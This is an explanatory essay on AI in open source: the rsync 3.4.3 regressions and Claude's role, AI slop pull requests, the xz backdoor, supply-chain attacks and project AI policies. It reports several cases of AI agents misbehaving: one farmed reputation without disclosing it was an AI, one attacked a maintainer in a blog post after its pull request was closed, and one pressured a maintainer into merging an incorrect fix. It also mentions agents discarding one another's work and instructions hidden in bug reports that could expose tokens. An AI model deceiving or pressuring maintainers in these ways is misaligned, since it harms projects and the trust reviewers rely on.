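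Version 3.4.3 closed this gap by sending more file operations through a function that refuses to leave the permitted directory. Some backup scripts, however, use a path that briefly appears to leave its starting point:

```
rsync -a --link-dest=../monday /home/ server::backups/tuesday/
```

This command makes Tuesday's backup. With the `--link-dest` option, rsync compares each file with Monday's backup and, if the file hasn't changed, links to the existing copy instead of storing a second one. The two dots mean "one directory up", so the path goes from `tuesday` up to `backups` and down to `monday`, without leaving the directory that the daemon may use. Version 3.4.3 still rejected this path on daemons with the non-default setting, so incremental backups of this kind failed.

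The release had other regressions too. A daemon that served a computer's whole file system, for example, could no longer answer some ordinary requests.

Users couldn't tell from the version number whether they had the problem, because Ubuntu had copied the May security fixes, along with their regressions, into its own package of rsync 3.4.1. Ubuntu added the repairs for those regressions on June 8, the same day Tridgell released them (Deslauriers, 2026, *rsync 3.4.1+ds1-7ubuntu0.3 (Accepted)*).

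### What AI wrote and what caused the failures

Critics blamed Claude for the failed backups. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* describes Tridgell's reply, a post called "rsync and outrage". He said that he had designed a new Python test suite himself, that Claude had helped write parts of it, and that he had "reviewed every part of it". He also said he had used two other companies' AI tools, Codex and Gemini, to cross-check the suite. He accepted that 3.4.3 had broken some valid but uncommon uses of rsync, which neither the test suite nor his manual testing had covered.

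The rsync website gives two reasons for the number of regressions, and both would have applied even if Tridgell had written every line himself. The old test suite covered too little, and developers cannot let the public test a security release in advance, because that would reveal the vulnerabilities before users had the fix.

An earlier security fix, written without Claude, supports him because it broke legitimate uses in much the same way. rsync's release notes show that the fix, in version 3.4.0 from January 2025, introduced the function that later rejected the backups. At first, the function refused every symbolic link in a path, including harmless ones that users had set up on purpose, so rsync discarded valid updates. Version 3.4.3 fixed that regression on most systems but created the new one while using the function in more places. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026) attributes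 none of the commits in 3.4.0 to Claude.

The same count attributes 28 of the 34 commits in 3.4.3 to Claude. With only six others in the release, Claude probably helped with some of the security fixes, not only with tests. The count doesn't show who wrote the lines that rejected the backups, so this evidence isn't enough to blame or clear Claude.

Critics have a stronger case about the pace of change. OSnews put the recent changes to rsync at 16,000 lines added and 6,000 removed within a few weeks, in a program of about 65,000 lines that many users considered finished. One reader replied that most of the new code seemed to be the test suite, which cannot break anyone's backup. Even so, rsync's users had chosen an old, stable program, and it was now changing quickly.

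A commenter quoted in *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* suggested that AI had caused the regressions indirectly, because it found more security faults, fixing them required more changes than usual, and those changes broke more things. This is plausible and fits what Tridgell says about the reports. But the release notes for 3.4.3 don't identify which of the six faults people found with AI, and Tridgell found one of them himself while following up another.

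### Counting bugs after a public quarrel

On May 30, someone opened an issue on rsync's GitHub page with an obscene title and a screenshot of a complaint about Claude. The issue contained no bug report but drew at least 329 comments, and one user posted drawings of themselves strangling the person who committed the AI-assisted code. Such hostility was driving maintainers out before AI, and Tridgell's use of AI gave strangers a new reason for it.

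Another commenter asked whether regressions had actually become more common. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* tries to answer by dividing the bugs attributed to each release by the number of commits in it:

bugs per 10 commits = (bugs ÷ commits) × 10

The bugs came from GitHub, the project's mailing list and its older bug tracker. The table below shows the four most recent releases analysed. The last column gives the time from each release to the next, calculated from the release dates.

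| Release | Bugs | Commits | Commits attributed to Claude | Bugs per 10 commits | Days as newest release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4.0 | 6 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3.4.1 | 102 | 9 | 0 | 113.33 | 468 |
| 3.4.2 | 4 | 50 | 9 | 0.80 | 22 |
| 3.4.3 | 23 | 34 | 28 | 6.76 | 19 |

The analysis compares the two releases that contain Claude's commits with 35 that do not. The two Claude releases averaged 3.78 bugs per 10 commits, and 46% of all possible pairs of older releases averaged at least as many. Nine of the 35 had more bugs per 10 commits than release 3.4.3. The analysis concludes that the Claude releases look like any others.

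The analysis undermines that conclusion by counting each report from GitHub and the mailing list against whichever release was newest at the time. Version 3.4.1 was the newest for 15 months, so reports of faults of any age counted against it. The analysis calls it a broken release that nobody noticed, but many of its 102 bugs may have been in rsync for years. Version 3.4.1 received about one report every four or five days, while 3.4.3 received more than one a day, making 3.4.3 over five times worse by that measure. But the daily rate isn't a fair comparison either, because the quarrel sent many people looking for faults in 3.4.3.

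Dividing by commits creates another problem, because a commit that only adds tests lowers the bug rate without improving the program. If 20 of the 34 commits in 3.4.3 had only added tests, the other 14 would have had about 16 bugs per 10 commits. The analysis also counts a failed backup the same as a trivial fault, and describes its measure as a "blunt instrument". With only two releases to judge, it could have missed even a large effect. Its figures are not good evidence that Claude made rsync less reliable, but they can't rule it out.

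### More testers, more fixes and more regressions

On June 8, Tridgell (2026) apologised in *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes* and restored most of what version 3.4.3 had broken. Backups with relative paths worked again on systems whose kernel can confine a program to a directory. These backups still did not work on OpenBSD, older versions of Linux and some other systems, because the developers prioritised safety.

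He also set up a private mailing list so that more people could test security releases before publication. New testers needed someone he trusted to vouch for them. This rule is sensible because an offer of help to an overworked maintainer may come from an attacker.

rsync 3.5.0 followed on August 12 with fixes for 33 CVEs (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*). Every fix came with a test that fails on the old code. A user had publicly reported one of the faults in 2021 as a speed problem, but nobody recognised it then as a security risk. The developers also prepared patches for two older versions so that distributions could protect users who weren't ready to upgrade.

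The rsync release notes thank six people who joined the project's administrators to sort reports, write tests and review pull requests. They also had to agree on where a security fault ends and expected behaviour begins, which the notes call "surprisingly difficult". One of the six, Omar Elsayed, had reported a fault that version 3.4.3 fixed. His security report brought rsync the kind of colleague that Zig's maintainers look for among newcomers' pull requests.

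Even with more tests and testers, 3.5.0 introduced regressions. Debian added three patches for them to its package. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.1 Fixes Path Regressions, Adds Protocol 33* (2026) reports that version 3.5.1, in September, fixed several more. Rsync could again follow linked directories that a user had named explicitly, and read from pipes in some set-ups where 3.5.0 had stopped it. These problems closely resemble the ones in 3.4.3. The new tests may have prevented many other regressions, but there is no way to know how many.

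Distributions had trouble checking the repairs. A tester for Fedora (2026), another Linux distribution, warned that Fedora's rsync tests seemed very minimal because they had missed the failures in version 3.4.3. The tester asked whether everything worked now.

AI helped Tridgell write tests faster, but the total work grew until it needed a team. The 16,000 new lines that alarmed rsync's users would be a small part of a full rewrite.

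### How much slop maintainers identify

Maintainers receive low-value AI-generated pull requests as well as security reports. To measure how many, Vanderose and two colleagues searched 10,000 popular, long-established GitHub projects for pull requests with titles or labels that called them "slop", "AI spam" or something similar, since maintainers often rename or tag such submissions. The search found 1,959 pull requests. The researchers read them all and removed 173 false matches, such as those where "slop" meant something else, leaving 1,786.

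Maintainers flagged a handful a month until late summer 2025. The count rose from 13 in September to 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May. It stayed near that level through July, when the data ends.

All of these pull requests went to 76 of the 10,000 projects, and half of the 76 received fewer than five each. Two projects received 42% of them. Transformers, a machine-learning library from the AI company Hugging Face, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. The pull requests came from 1,074 senders, most of whom sent just one, so a project could not solve the problem by blocking a few persistent people.

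The count of 335 pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop across 10,000 projects in July 2026 is certainly too low, because it misses every project whose maintainers close slop without calling it that. Afroz and colleagues found about 520 extra pull requests a week, or 6.8%, in 294 popular projects, which implies that those projects received roughly 35,000 a month in 2025. The flagged pull requests would be only about 1% of that. The Linux Foundation's respondents put low-quality or AI-generated work at a quarter of their queues, but that figure relies on impressions and includes good AI-written code. The true share of slop probably lies between 1% and a quarter.

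Part of the rise may also have come from maintainers applying the phrase "AI slop", as it became popular, to submissions they would once have closed without comment. In 117 cases, the only reason maintainers gave was that a pull request looked AI-generated, which is little more than suspicion. Few contributors objected, but a wrongly accused newcomer might leave without objecting.

The flagged pull requests don't seem to take much time individually. A typical one changed 37 lines, and maintainers closed half of the unmerged ones within about six hours. If each needed ten minutes, all 335 from July would have taken 56 hours. Slop that a maintainer can recognise at a glance is an irritation, but plausible pull requests probably take more time, because somebody has to read them properly to find out whether they are any good.

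Afroz and colleagues found that one-time contributors' success rate fell, which gives a sense of that burden. In 2025, maintainers had to review two and a half of these pull requests for each one they accepted, up from two before. The researchers also interviewed practitioners, drew up 11 possible remedies and tested them in a survey. Many projects have since begun to limit who may send pull requests.

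### Where the saved time goes

In the Linux Foundation's survey, three in four maintainers used AI to help check contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. People who used AI estimated that it halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%.

Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests a month and each takes half an hour to review, for a total of 50 hours. If AI cuts the review time to 18 minutes each, the total falls to 30 hours and returns to 50 only when the project receives 167 pull requests a month. By this estimate, maintainers should have gained time if pull requests grew by a tenth, but lost time if they doubled. This could explain why maintainers of the largest projects worry most about burnout.

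The estimate probably overstates how much time AI saves, because people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The savings also shrank as tasks became harder. On the most complex tasks, which would surely include reviewing a large rewrite, about one in five developers said AI slowed them down.

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to revert did not rise. This counts against the belief that working faster must lower quality.

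The firm's share of reverted changes is less informative for maintainers than it seems. The firm's reviewers were paid and knew the people whose code they read. If the number of changes doubles and the same share is reverted, the number of reverts also doubles, and someone has to deal with each one. Reverts also reflect only the faults that someone noticed and chose to handle by undoing the change. Rsync's developers mostly repaired the faulty changes in 3.4.3 instead of reverting them, so a count of reverts would have missed many of the problems.

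Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not grow to match. At the upper end, developers did more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of the extra code may have made the releases better, but someone still has to decide what goes into a release, test it and repair it, and those steps have not sped up nearly as much. Bun's team also took far longer to release the Rust version than its agents took to write it.

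AI most reduces the work of writing code and tests, which anyone with an agent can now do. It adds to the work of deciding which reports are real, which changes belong in the project and which users a fix might harm, and only a few people have the knowledge and access to do that. Some of this work also falls to packagers. Ubuntu and Debian, for example, had to repair rsync's security fixes in their own versions. Helping newcomers may also take longer. In the Linux Foundation's survey, maintainers who said new contributors now need more mentoring outnumbered those who said they need less.

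A maintainer who uses agents to rewrite a project avoids the queue of pull requests and saves months of coding. But other people's agents can then search the new code for faults, and their reports go to the same maintainer. A volunteer who maintains a popular library would then be in Tridgell's position, but might not find six people to help.

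## Whether large rewrites make xz-style attacks easier

A maintainer who needs help has to trust whoever offers it. Between 2021 and 2024, an attacker exploited that trust to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, in xz. Most Linux systems include xz, which is a set of compression tools, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it.

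The attacker did not rewrite xz, and no publicly known supply chain attack has used a large rewrite to hide malicious code. The claim that cheap rewrites make such attacks easier is therefore an inference from how the xz attack worked and what AI agents can now do.

### How a stranger came to publish xz

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009, mostly alone and without pay. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small, harmless patch, and more followed. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), people with no history in the project began complaining in April 2022 that Collin was too slow. One of them, "Jigar Kumar", wrote that nothing would progress until xz had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". "Dennis Ens" said he was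 sorry to hear it and asked why Collin didn't hand the project over.

Many of the complainers' email addresses have never appeared anywhere else, so the attacker probably invented them to push Collin into sharing control. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer". Jia Tan was merging changes alone by December 2022 and building releases by March 2023.

Jia Tan earned this position with useful work. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified every line that Jia Tan changed in xz and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches competently, answered users' questions and ran the automated tests. Only eight commits, all from 2024, contained malicious code. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500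 patches by Jia Tan across several projects.

In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to xz's public repository, hidden inside binary files that appeared to be test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and a reviewer can't read them as text, so the new ones attracted little attention. Jia Tan put the instructions for unpacking the backdoor only in the release archive, the bundle of files that distributions download and build. Release archives often contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so the difference was not suspicious in itself.

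The attack targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian and some other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, the program that starts services, and this change made it load xz's library. The attacker could have used a secret key to run commands on an affected server without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time. A refused login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3 (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on March 29, 2024. The malicious releases had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but few systems in everyday use.

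Event-stream, a JavaScript library, changed hands much faster. In 2018 its maintainer, who had lost interest in it, gave publishing rights to a stranger who offered to take over. The new maintainer added a dependency that later carried code for stealing bitcoin from users of one wallet program.

### Earning trust with agents

Jia Tan took 14 months to go from a first patch to merging changes alone. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, and offered to work on his open issues. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent's GitHub profile dated from February 1 and did not mention that it was an AI. Within days the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted commits from it.

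Lawson works for Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages. Socket called the agent's behaviour "reputation farming", meaning that it got contributions accepted in order to look trustworthy. The contributions were harmless. The account also advertised paid help with setting up AI agents, so its owner may simply have wanted customers. Socket worries that an attacker could build the same record just as quickly.

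This record is still much less extensive than Jia Tan's. Kai Gritun had roughly one commit in each project, and accepting a small fix does not give the contributor permission to publish releases. Andrew Lamb would also have given the agent low priority, because he prefers GitHub accounts more than a year old.

Agents probably help an attacker more by allowing many attempts at once. As an invented example, suppose one project in 50 would eventually give a helpful stranger the right to publish. An attacker who spends two years on a single project has a 2% chance of success. If agents let the same attacker work on 100 projects at once, the chance of getting that right on at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Agents are good at the kind of chores Jia Tan did, and Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan already used automatic translation for unfamiliar languages.

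Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody builds a personal reputation from them. That would work only if contributors admitted to using a tool, which an attacker would not do.

An attacker could gain a tired maintainer's trust faster by offering a finished port of their project. Such a port would once have shown that someone had spent a year on it. At the price per line of Bun's port, an agent could translate a 5,000-line library for about $1,500. The contributor would then know the new code better than the maintainer did, which would give the maintainer a natural reason to share the right to merge and publish. No known attacker has tried this, but a maintainer who receives such an offer should treat it as evidence of only a few days' work.

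### Pressure that never tires

The complaints to Collin came from a few invented people over about two months. An agent can keep up this kind of pressure at almost no cost, and two incidents in 2026 suggest how it might do this.

In February, an AI agent opened a pull request for matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it, and the agent responded with a blog post attacking him personally (Willison, 2026), but he did not give in.

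In May, an agent submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the Fedora installer. It's FOSS reports that when a maintainer objected, the agent kept sending AI-written justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged it. The Anaconda team later reverted the change, but two related pull requests had already gone out in a release. The owner of the account the agent used said that someone had stolen his login and that he was not behind the agent.

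There is no evidence that either agent was trying to plant a backdoor. The Anaconda case is still worrying because the maintainer had correctly noticed a problem. A rewrite would make such an argument harder for a maintainer to win. A maintainer who objects to one function in 50,000 new lines may get a plausible answer within a minute, and still has thousands of other functions to check.

### Why a maintainer with agents may not need a stranger

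Cheap AI could also have stopped the xz attack early. Collin accepted Jia Tan's help because, as he wrote in May 2022, his resources were "too limited". With a coding agent, he could have fixed compiler warnings, updated the documentation and sorted bug reports without giving anyone access.

*575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes how a maintainer of Perl packages used an AI tool that worked through a queue of tasks, even while he slept. In three weeks he reviewed and merged 575 pull requests in 20 repositories and published 58 releases. The changes fixed memory leaks, security holes and bugs that had been neglected for years. He denies letting an AI commit unchecked code. But he averaged 27 pull requests a day, which leaves about 18 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, before any time spent on releases.

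AI also creates work that a maintainer can't easily do alone. Rsync needed six new administrators to cope with AI-assisted security reports, and a compression library that reads untrusted files would probably attract many such reports today. Agents would have spared Collin some of the chores that made Jia Tan useful, but he might soon have needed help with security reports instead.

Agents also can't take over a project when its maintainer wants to stop. A maintainer who has worked with agents and no other people may hand the project to a stranger, as event-stream's maintainer did.

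### Hiding a small change in a large one

A few days after adding the backdoor files, Jia Tan used a typo to disable xz's support for Landlock, a Linux security feature that limits what a program can do. xz's build instructions checked whether a computer supported Landlock by compiling a short test program. The typo made that program fail to compile, so the build always left the protection off. The project's history lists Collin as the person who committed the change, and he probably missed the typo.

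A malicious line that a reviewer could miss in a small change is much harder to catch in a rewrite. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of a million new lines has about a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. Reviewers can improve their chances by starting with the build instructions and the code that handles logins, but an attacker can also guess where they will look.

A rewrite also weakens the comparisons that people use to spot an attack. If a text library that has never used the network starts opening connections, the lines that do it normally stand out as a change, but after a rewrite every line is new. Performance is also harder to compare. Freund investigated a half-second delay because he knew how long a login should take. If xz had just been rewritten in another language, he might reasonably have blamed the new code. Chardet 7 was so much faster than its predecessor that anyone comparing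 the two would have missed a small delay in it.

Running the old and new versions on the same inputs would still reveal many accidental changes, but it would not have exposed the xz backdoor's hidden commands, because the backdoor ran them only for someone with the attacker's secret key.

On the other hand, a large rewrite attracts public scrutiny, which gives an attacker who needs to go unnoticed good reason to avoid it. Critics counted the unsafe blocks in Bun's port, testers reported its regressions, and there was a long public argument about its safety. Jia Tan chose a quiet project with about ten active people in its chat channel. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in xz during the months when Jia Tan added the backdoor, and 322 after Freund's warning.

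A constant flow of automated changes may hide an attack better. Bun's automated account, robobun, was making more than 500 commits a day before version 1.4, and a malicious commit from that account would look like the others. This is an inference too, and nobody has reported such an attack on Bun. However, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a warning that attackers "are beginning to probe AI-based code systems".

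### What a rewrite might remove

If someone unaware of the backdoor had ported xz to Rust in March 2024, they would probably have disabled it by accident. The backdoor relied on the old build instructions to unpack it, and on a feature of C programs on Linux that chooses between versions of a function when a program starts. A Rust version with new build instructions would have had neither. The binary test files that hid the backdoor might have survived, because a port reuses the old tests, but nothing would have unpacked them.

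A flaw that looks like ordinary behaviour is more likely to survive a rewrite. If an attacker had removed a permission check from the old program, an agent told to preserve the program's behaviour would leave the check out of the new one. An attacker who can edit the tests can also add a test that passes only if the flaw is present.

A rewrite can also make recovery from an attack harder. Debian withdrew the malicious xz on the day it learned of the backdoor and went back to version 5.4.5. Jia Tan had already taken over releases when that version came out, so Collin still had to check almost three years of their commits. He could do this because each commit was small and had a date and a stated purpose. If the suspect contribution is a single commit of a million lines, checking it means reading the whole program. It may be quicker to return to the code from before the rewrite, provided someone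 has kept fixing it.

### Replacement libraries from strangers

Attackers can create a new library instead of joining an existing project. Some developers worry about pull requests that offer to replace an old dependency with a newer, faster one. The new library may work, pass its tests and contain no harmful code at first, but its owner can publish a malicious update once enough projects have adopted it.

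Event-stream's new maintainer used a similar method in 2018, adding a dependency first and the malicious code later. At the time, anyone trying this with a whole library had to write one good enough for people to adopt. An agent can now write such a library in an afternoon, along with documentation and a website. One in eight of the critical repositories that Andrew Nesbitt examined was dead, so the offer of a replacement may be worth accepting.

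Reading the pull request does not help much, because the owner might publish harmful code later. A maintainer can keep later updates out by copying the new code into the project or specifying one exact version.

### How recent attackers got in

Most of the recent attackers stole the access of someone who was already trusted, or broke into the system that built the releases, rather than spending years earning trust.

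| Attack | Date | How the attacker was able to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| event-stream | 2018 | The maintainer gave a stranger the publishing rights |
| xz | 2024 | The maintainer shared control after months of useful work |
| debug and chalk | September 2025 | A fake email tricked a maintainer into giving up his login |
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | Malware stole developers' publishing tokens |
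| Axios | March 2026 | The attacker took over a maintainer's account |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | A compromised tool in the build system exposed publishing credentials |
| LiteLLM | October 2026 | The attacker used stolen GitHub tokens |
| bee-js | November 2026 | The attacker abused the project's release process |

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. When a developer installed an infected npm package, the worm searched the computer for tokens, which are codes that stand in for a login, and used them to infect that developer's own packages. It spread to hundreds of packages without anyone having to gain a maintainer's trust.

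LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many AI models, was attacked twice within seven months. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used tokens from GitHub's command-line tool in the second attack. *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes malicious releases that stole the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and installed backdoors.

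All six attacks from 2025 and 2026 in the table came through stolen access or the build system. They are well-known cases, not a random sample, and a patient attack like the one on xz might still be undiscovered. But they suggest that the amount of code in a release seldom matters to an attacker. An attacker with a stolen token needs only a few lines or one new dependency to reach everyone who installs the next version. Bun would be just as exposed to a stolen token if people had written all of its code.

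AI rewrites could indirectly make these attacks easier. Users may notice an unexpected release from a project that publishes twice a year, but one more would hardly have stood out among the six that chardet published in the weeks after its rewrite. If a maintainer runs dozens of agents on a computer that holds publishing tokens, an infected dependency or a malicious instruction hidden in a bug report could also expose those tokens. Sumner had a milder problem with agents' access when his agents discarded one another's work using commands he had not thought to forbid. Keeping publishing tokens off the machines where agents work is a simple precaution that would also help against worms like Shai-Hulud.

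### Reproducible builds and signed provenance

A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and tools gets an identical file. Outsiders can then check that a published program came from the public code.

This would not have stopped the xz attack on its own. Debian built xz from the release archive, so anyone who repeated Debian's build from the same archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Building directly from the public repository would have helped more, because the repository lacked the instructions for unpacking the backdoor. Arch Linux switched to this method for xz on the day Freund reported the problem. Jia Tan could have put the instructions in the repository instead, but more people would have had a chance to see them there.

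Comparing each release archive with the repository takes less effort, but it produces many false alarms. One in five of the updates Imtiaz and Williams examined had at least one file they could not trace to the source. Projects would first have to stop adding generated files to their archives, or publish the exact steps that create them.

Signed provenance is a tamper-protected record of the source code and build system that produced a file. If users accept only releases with a valid record from the project's own build system, an attacker with a stolen registry token can't simply upload a file from another computer. Signed provenance is weaker against an attacker who controls the official release process, as in the bee-js case, because that process could attach a valid record to the malicious version.

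Both defences work as well for a million-line rewrite as for a small fix. They can prove that the program matches its source code, but not that anyone has read the code or that its author was honest.

### A second person's approval

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each module, so that no maintainer can approve it alone. Reviewers would also draw on trial runs in an isolated environment and monitoring of contributors' behaviour. The paper argues that this approach would have made the xz attack significantly harder.

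The requirement would have stopped Jia Tan from publishing the altered archive alone. But the obvious second person was Collin, who trusted Jia Tan and had apparently committed the Landlock typo. He would have needed to compare the archive with the repository, not just review the public changes.

In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attackers used the stolen tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them, according to Arghire. If a token is enough to approve a release, someone who steals two people's tokens can act as both of them. Approval is much harder to fake if each person has to touch a physical security key at the time of release.

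A second approver should have a narrower job than reading the whole rewrite. That person could build the release from the public code, compare the result with the file awaiting publication, and read the build instructions, the list of dependencies and any code that runs during installation. These parts are short even in a large program, and the xz and event-stream attackers made some of their most important changes there.

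About half of the most popular npm packages have only one maintainer, so nobody else can give a second approval. Adding a stranger just to satisfy the rule would repeat Collin's mistake. Registries or companies that depend on a package could provide approvers, but somebody would have to pay them.

### Waiting before an update

Users can protect themselves without the maintainer's help by waiting a few days after a new version's release before installing it. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the programmer William Woodruff's case for this practice. Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that someone usually detected them within a week of the malicious release. He estimated that waiting seven days would cut users' exposure by 80–90%, for free.

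Xz was one of his ten cases, and a week's delay would not have been enough. The first malicious version came out on February 24, 2024, 33 days before Freund reported it, and the second came out 19 days before. Debian's much longer delay kept the backdoor out of its stable edition, because Debian tries new versions in its unstable and testing editions first. The attacker seems to have understood this, because Jia Tan and apparent allies urged Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu to take the new versions quickly. Distributions have reason to slow down when a stranger presses them to take an update that fixes nothing urgent.

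Cal Paterson, another programmer, objected that people who wait to install new releases are relying on others to be attacked first. Woodruff replied that they rely mainly on security companies, which make money from finding malware and so scan new packages. Paterson would prefer registries to hold every release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners could examine it then, and the registry could notify all the maintainers of the release. This would have given LiteLLM's maintainers a chance to object. It would have helped less with xz, because the attacker was one of the maintainers and Collin already expected new releases.

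A week is also a short wait for a rewrite. Scanners look for signs of malware, such as code that collects passwords, and a well-hidden backdoor among a million unfamiliar lines may show none. Ordinary regressions can take more than a week to appear. Months of public testing did not catch Bun's HTTP/2 fault, for example. Users who can stay on a supported old version have good reason to wait several months.

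### When waiting is dangerous

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, gave the best evidence against waiting (summarised in Willison, 2026). About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for a security fault in an OCaml project, a website received probes for the same kind of fault. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public repositories. He also used his own agents to confirm that a slight hint of a bug can be enough to find it.

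Waiting seven days to update adds less risk than the roughly 1,000-fold difference between seven days and ten minutes suggests. The probes began before there was a release to install, so people who update at once were exposed too. Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two of such a patch reasonable. If it takes one week, someone who installs it immediately has been exposed for seven days, and waiting another week doubles that. A probe is also not a successful attack, and many flaws affect only users who have turned on a particular feature.

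Still, doubling the exposure is a serious risk for a program that anyone on the internet can reach. If security fixes could skip the wait, an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix. One of Brockmeier's readers suggested allowing the exception only for releases with a CVE number, but another replied that anyone can issue one. CVE numbers may also arrive too late. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said that GitHub used to assign them in two or three days but now took three to four weeks. His project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month.

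Letting urgent fixes skip the wait would be safer if someone other than the publisher read them first. At 200 lines an hour, a person can read a 20-line change in six minutes, and a company or distribution could do that for thousands of users.

If a maintainer delivers a fix only inside a rewrite, as chardet's maintainer and Bun's team did, users can't read the fix before installing it. They must choose between keeping a known flaw that attackers may already be probing and installing a program that few people have read. If maintainers release security fixes for the old code separately, users can install them the same day and take longer to review the rewrite.

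## What contribution policies and laws require of a rewrite

A maintainer has to provide separate security fixes, a second approver or a long trial period only if a project rule or a law requires it, though all three would help protect users from a faulty rewrite. Projects have written most of their AI rules since January 2026, and nearly all of these rules concern code from outside contributors.

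### What the policies have in common

In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub for written rules on contributors' use of AI. They found them in 245, about one in eight. They then added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, LLVM and Zig, and classified all 281 policies.

| What the policy does | Share of the 281 policies |
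| --- | --- |
| Permits or encourages AI-written code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI-written code | 14.9% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the contributor answerable for the change | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI-written comments and discussion | 27.8% |

These shares describe only projects that have a policy. Even if all 42 bans on AI-written code came from the 2,000 popular projects, only about 2% of those projects would ban it. The researchers found no rule in seven out of eight of the popular projects, so maintainers there decide case by case.

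In *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, Gooding (2026) describes projects from Rust to curl as tightening their rules. Yet Hora and colleagues found that a higher share of policies permit AI-written code than the 78% reported in a smaller, earlier study by two of the same researchers. Both can be true, because maintainers can accept AI-written code and still attach more conditions to it. Half of the 92 separate policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked have changed since they were created, in several cases to require better evidence or clearer disclosure.

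Projects are stricter about the use of AI in conversation than in code. The developers of Vector, a tool for collecting data from servers, encourage contributors to write code with AI but ask them to "keep conversations human".

### Disclosure, responsibility and size

Projects disagree about what contributors should disclose about their use of AI. The Linux kernel's developers ask for a note in the commit message when AI has helped, but they recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model, to avoid giving AI companies free advertising. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, requires contributors to delete any line that credits an AI tool as co-author. Debian's developers rejected an LLM ban in August 2026 and left disclosure voluntary (Pogorelec, 2026).

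Disclosure mostly helps reviewers. When a policy specifies where to disclose AI use, the place is nearly always the pull request description or the commit message. Hora and colleagues list no policy that requires disclosure in release notes. Someone who installs a package from npm or PyPI doesn't see the pull request or the commit, so a maintainer could follow a typical disclosure rule without telling users that AI had rewritten the program.

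Rules on responsibility are more uniform. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a satirical timeline of AI's effects on open source, dates LLVM's "human-in-the-loop" policy to January 2026. LLVM contributors may use any tool, but they must read its output before asking anyone else to review it and be able to answer questions about it. In the Linux kernel, only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

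Few projects directly limit the size of an AI-written change. Under Godot's rules, changes of fewer than 15 lines are presumed trivial, and larger ones may count as substantial. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, requires contributors to discuss significant changes with its team first, because the team had received unrequested AI-written features of 1,000 lines. Bun's port was about 1,000 times the size of those features.

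GCC, a collection of compilers, bases its limit on AI contributions on copyright. In July 2026 its steering committee decided to reject any "legally significant" change based on AI output, meaning one original enough for copyright to cover. According to *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* (2026), a Russian news report, editing the output by hand does not make it acceptable. Maintainers may accept AI-generated tests of any size, and small AI-generated changes if contributors label them. An AI rewrite of a whole compiler would almost certainly be legally significant, but an AI agent could write the tests for a rewrite done by people. The committee plans to revise the rule as the law becomes clearer.

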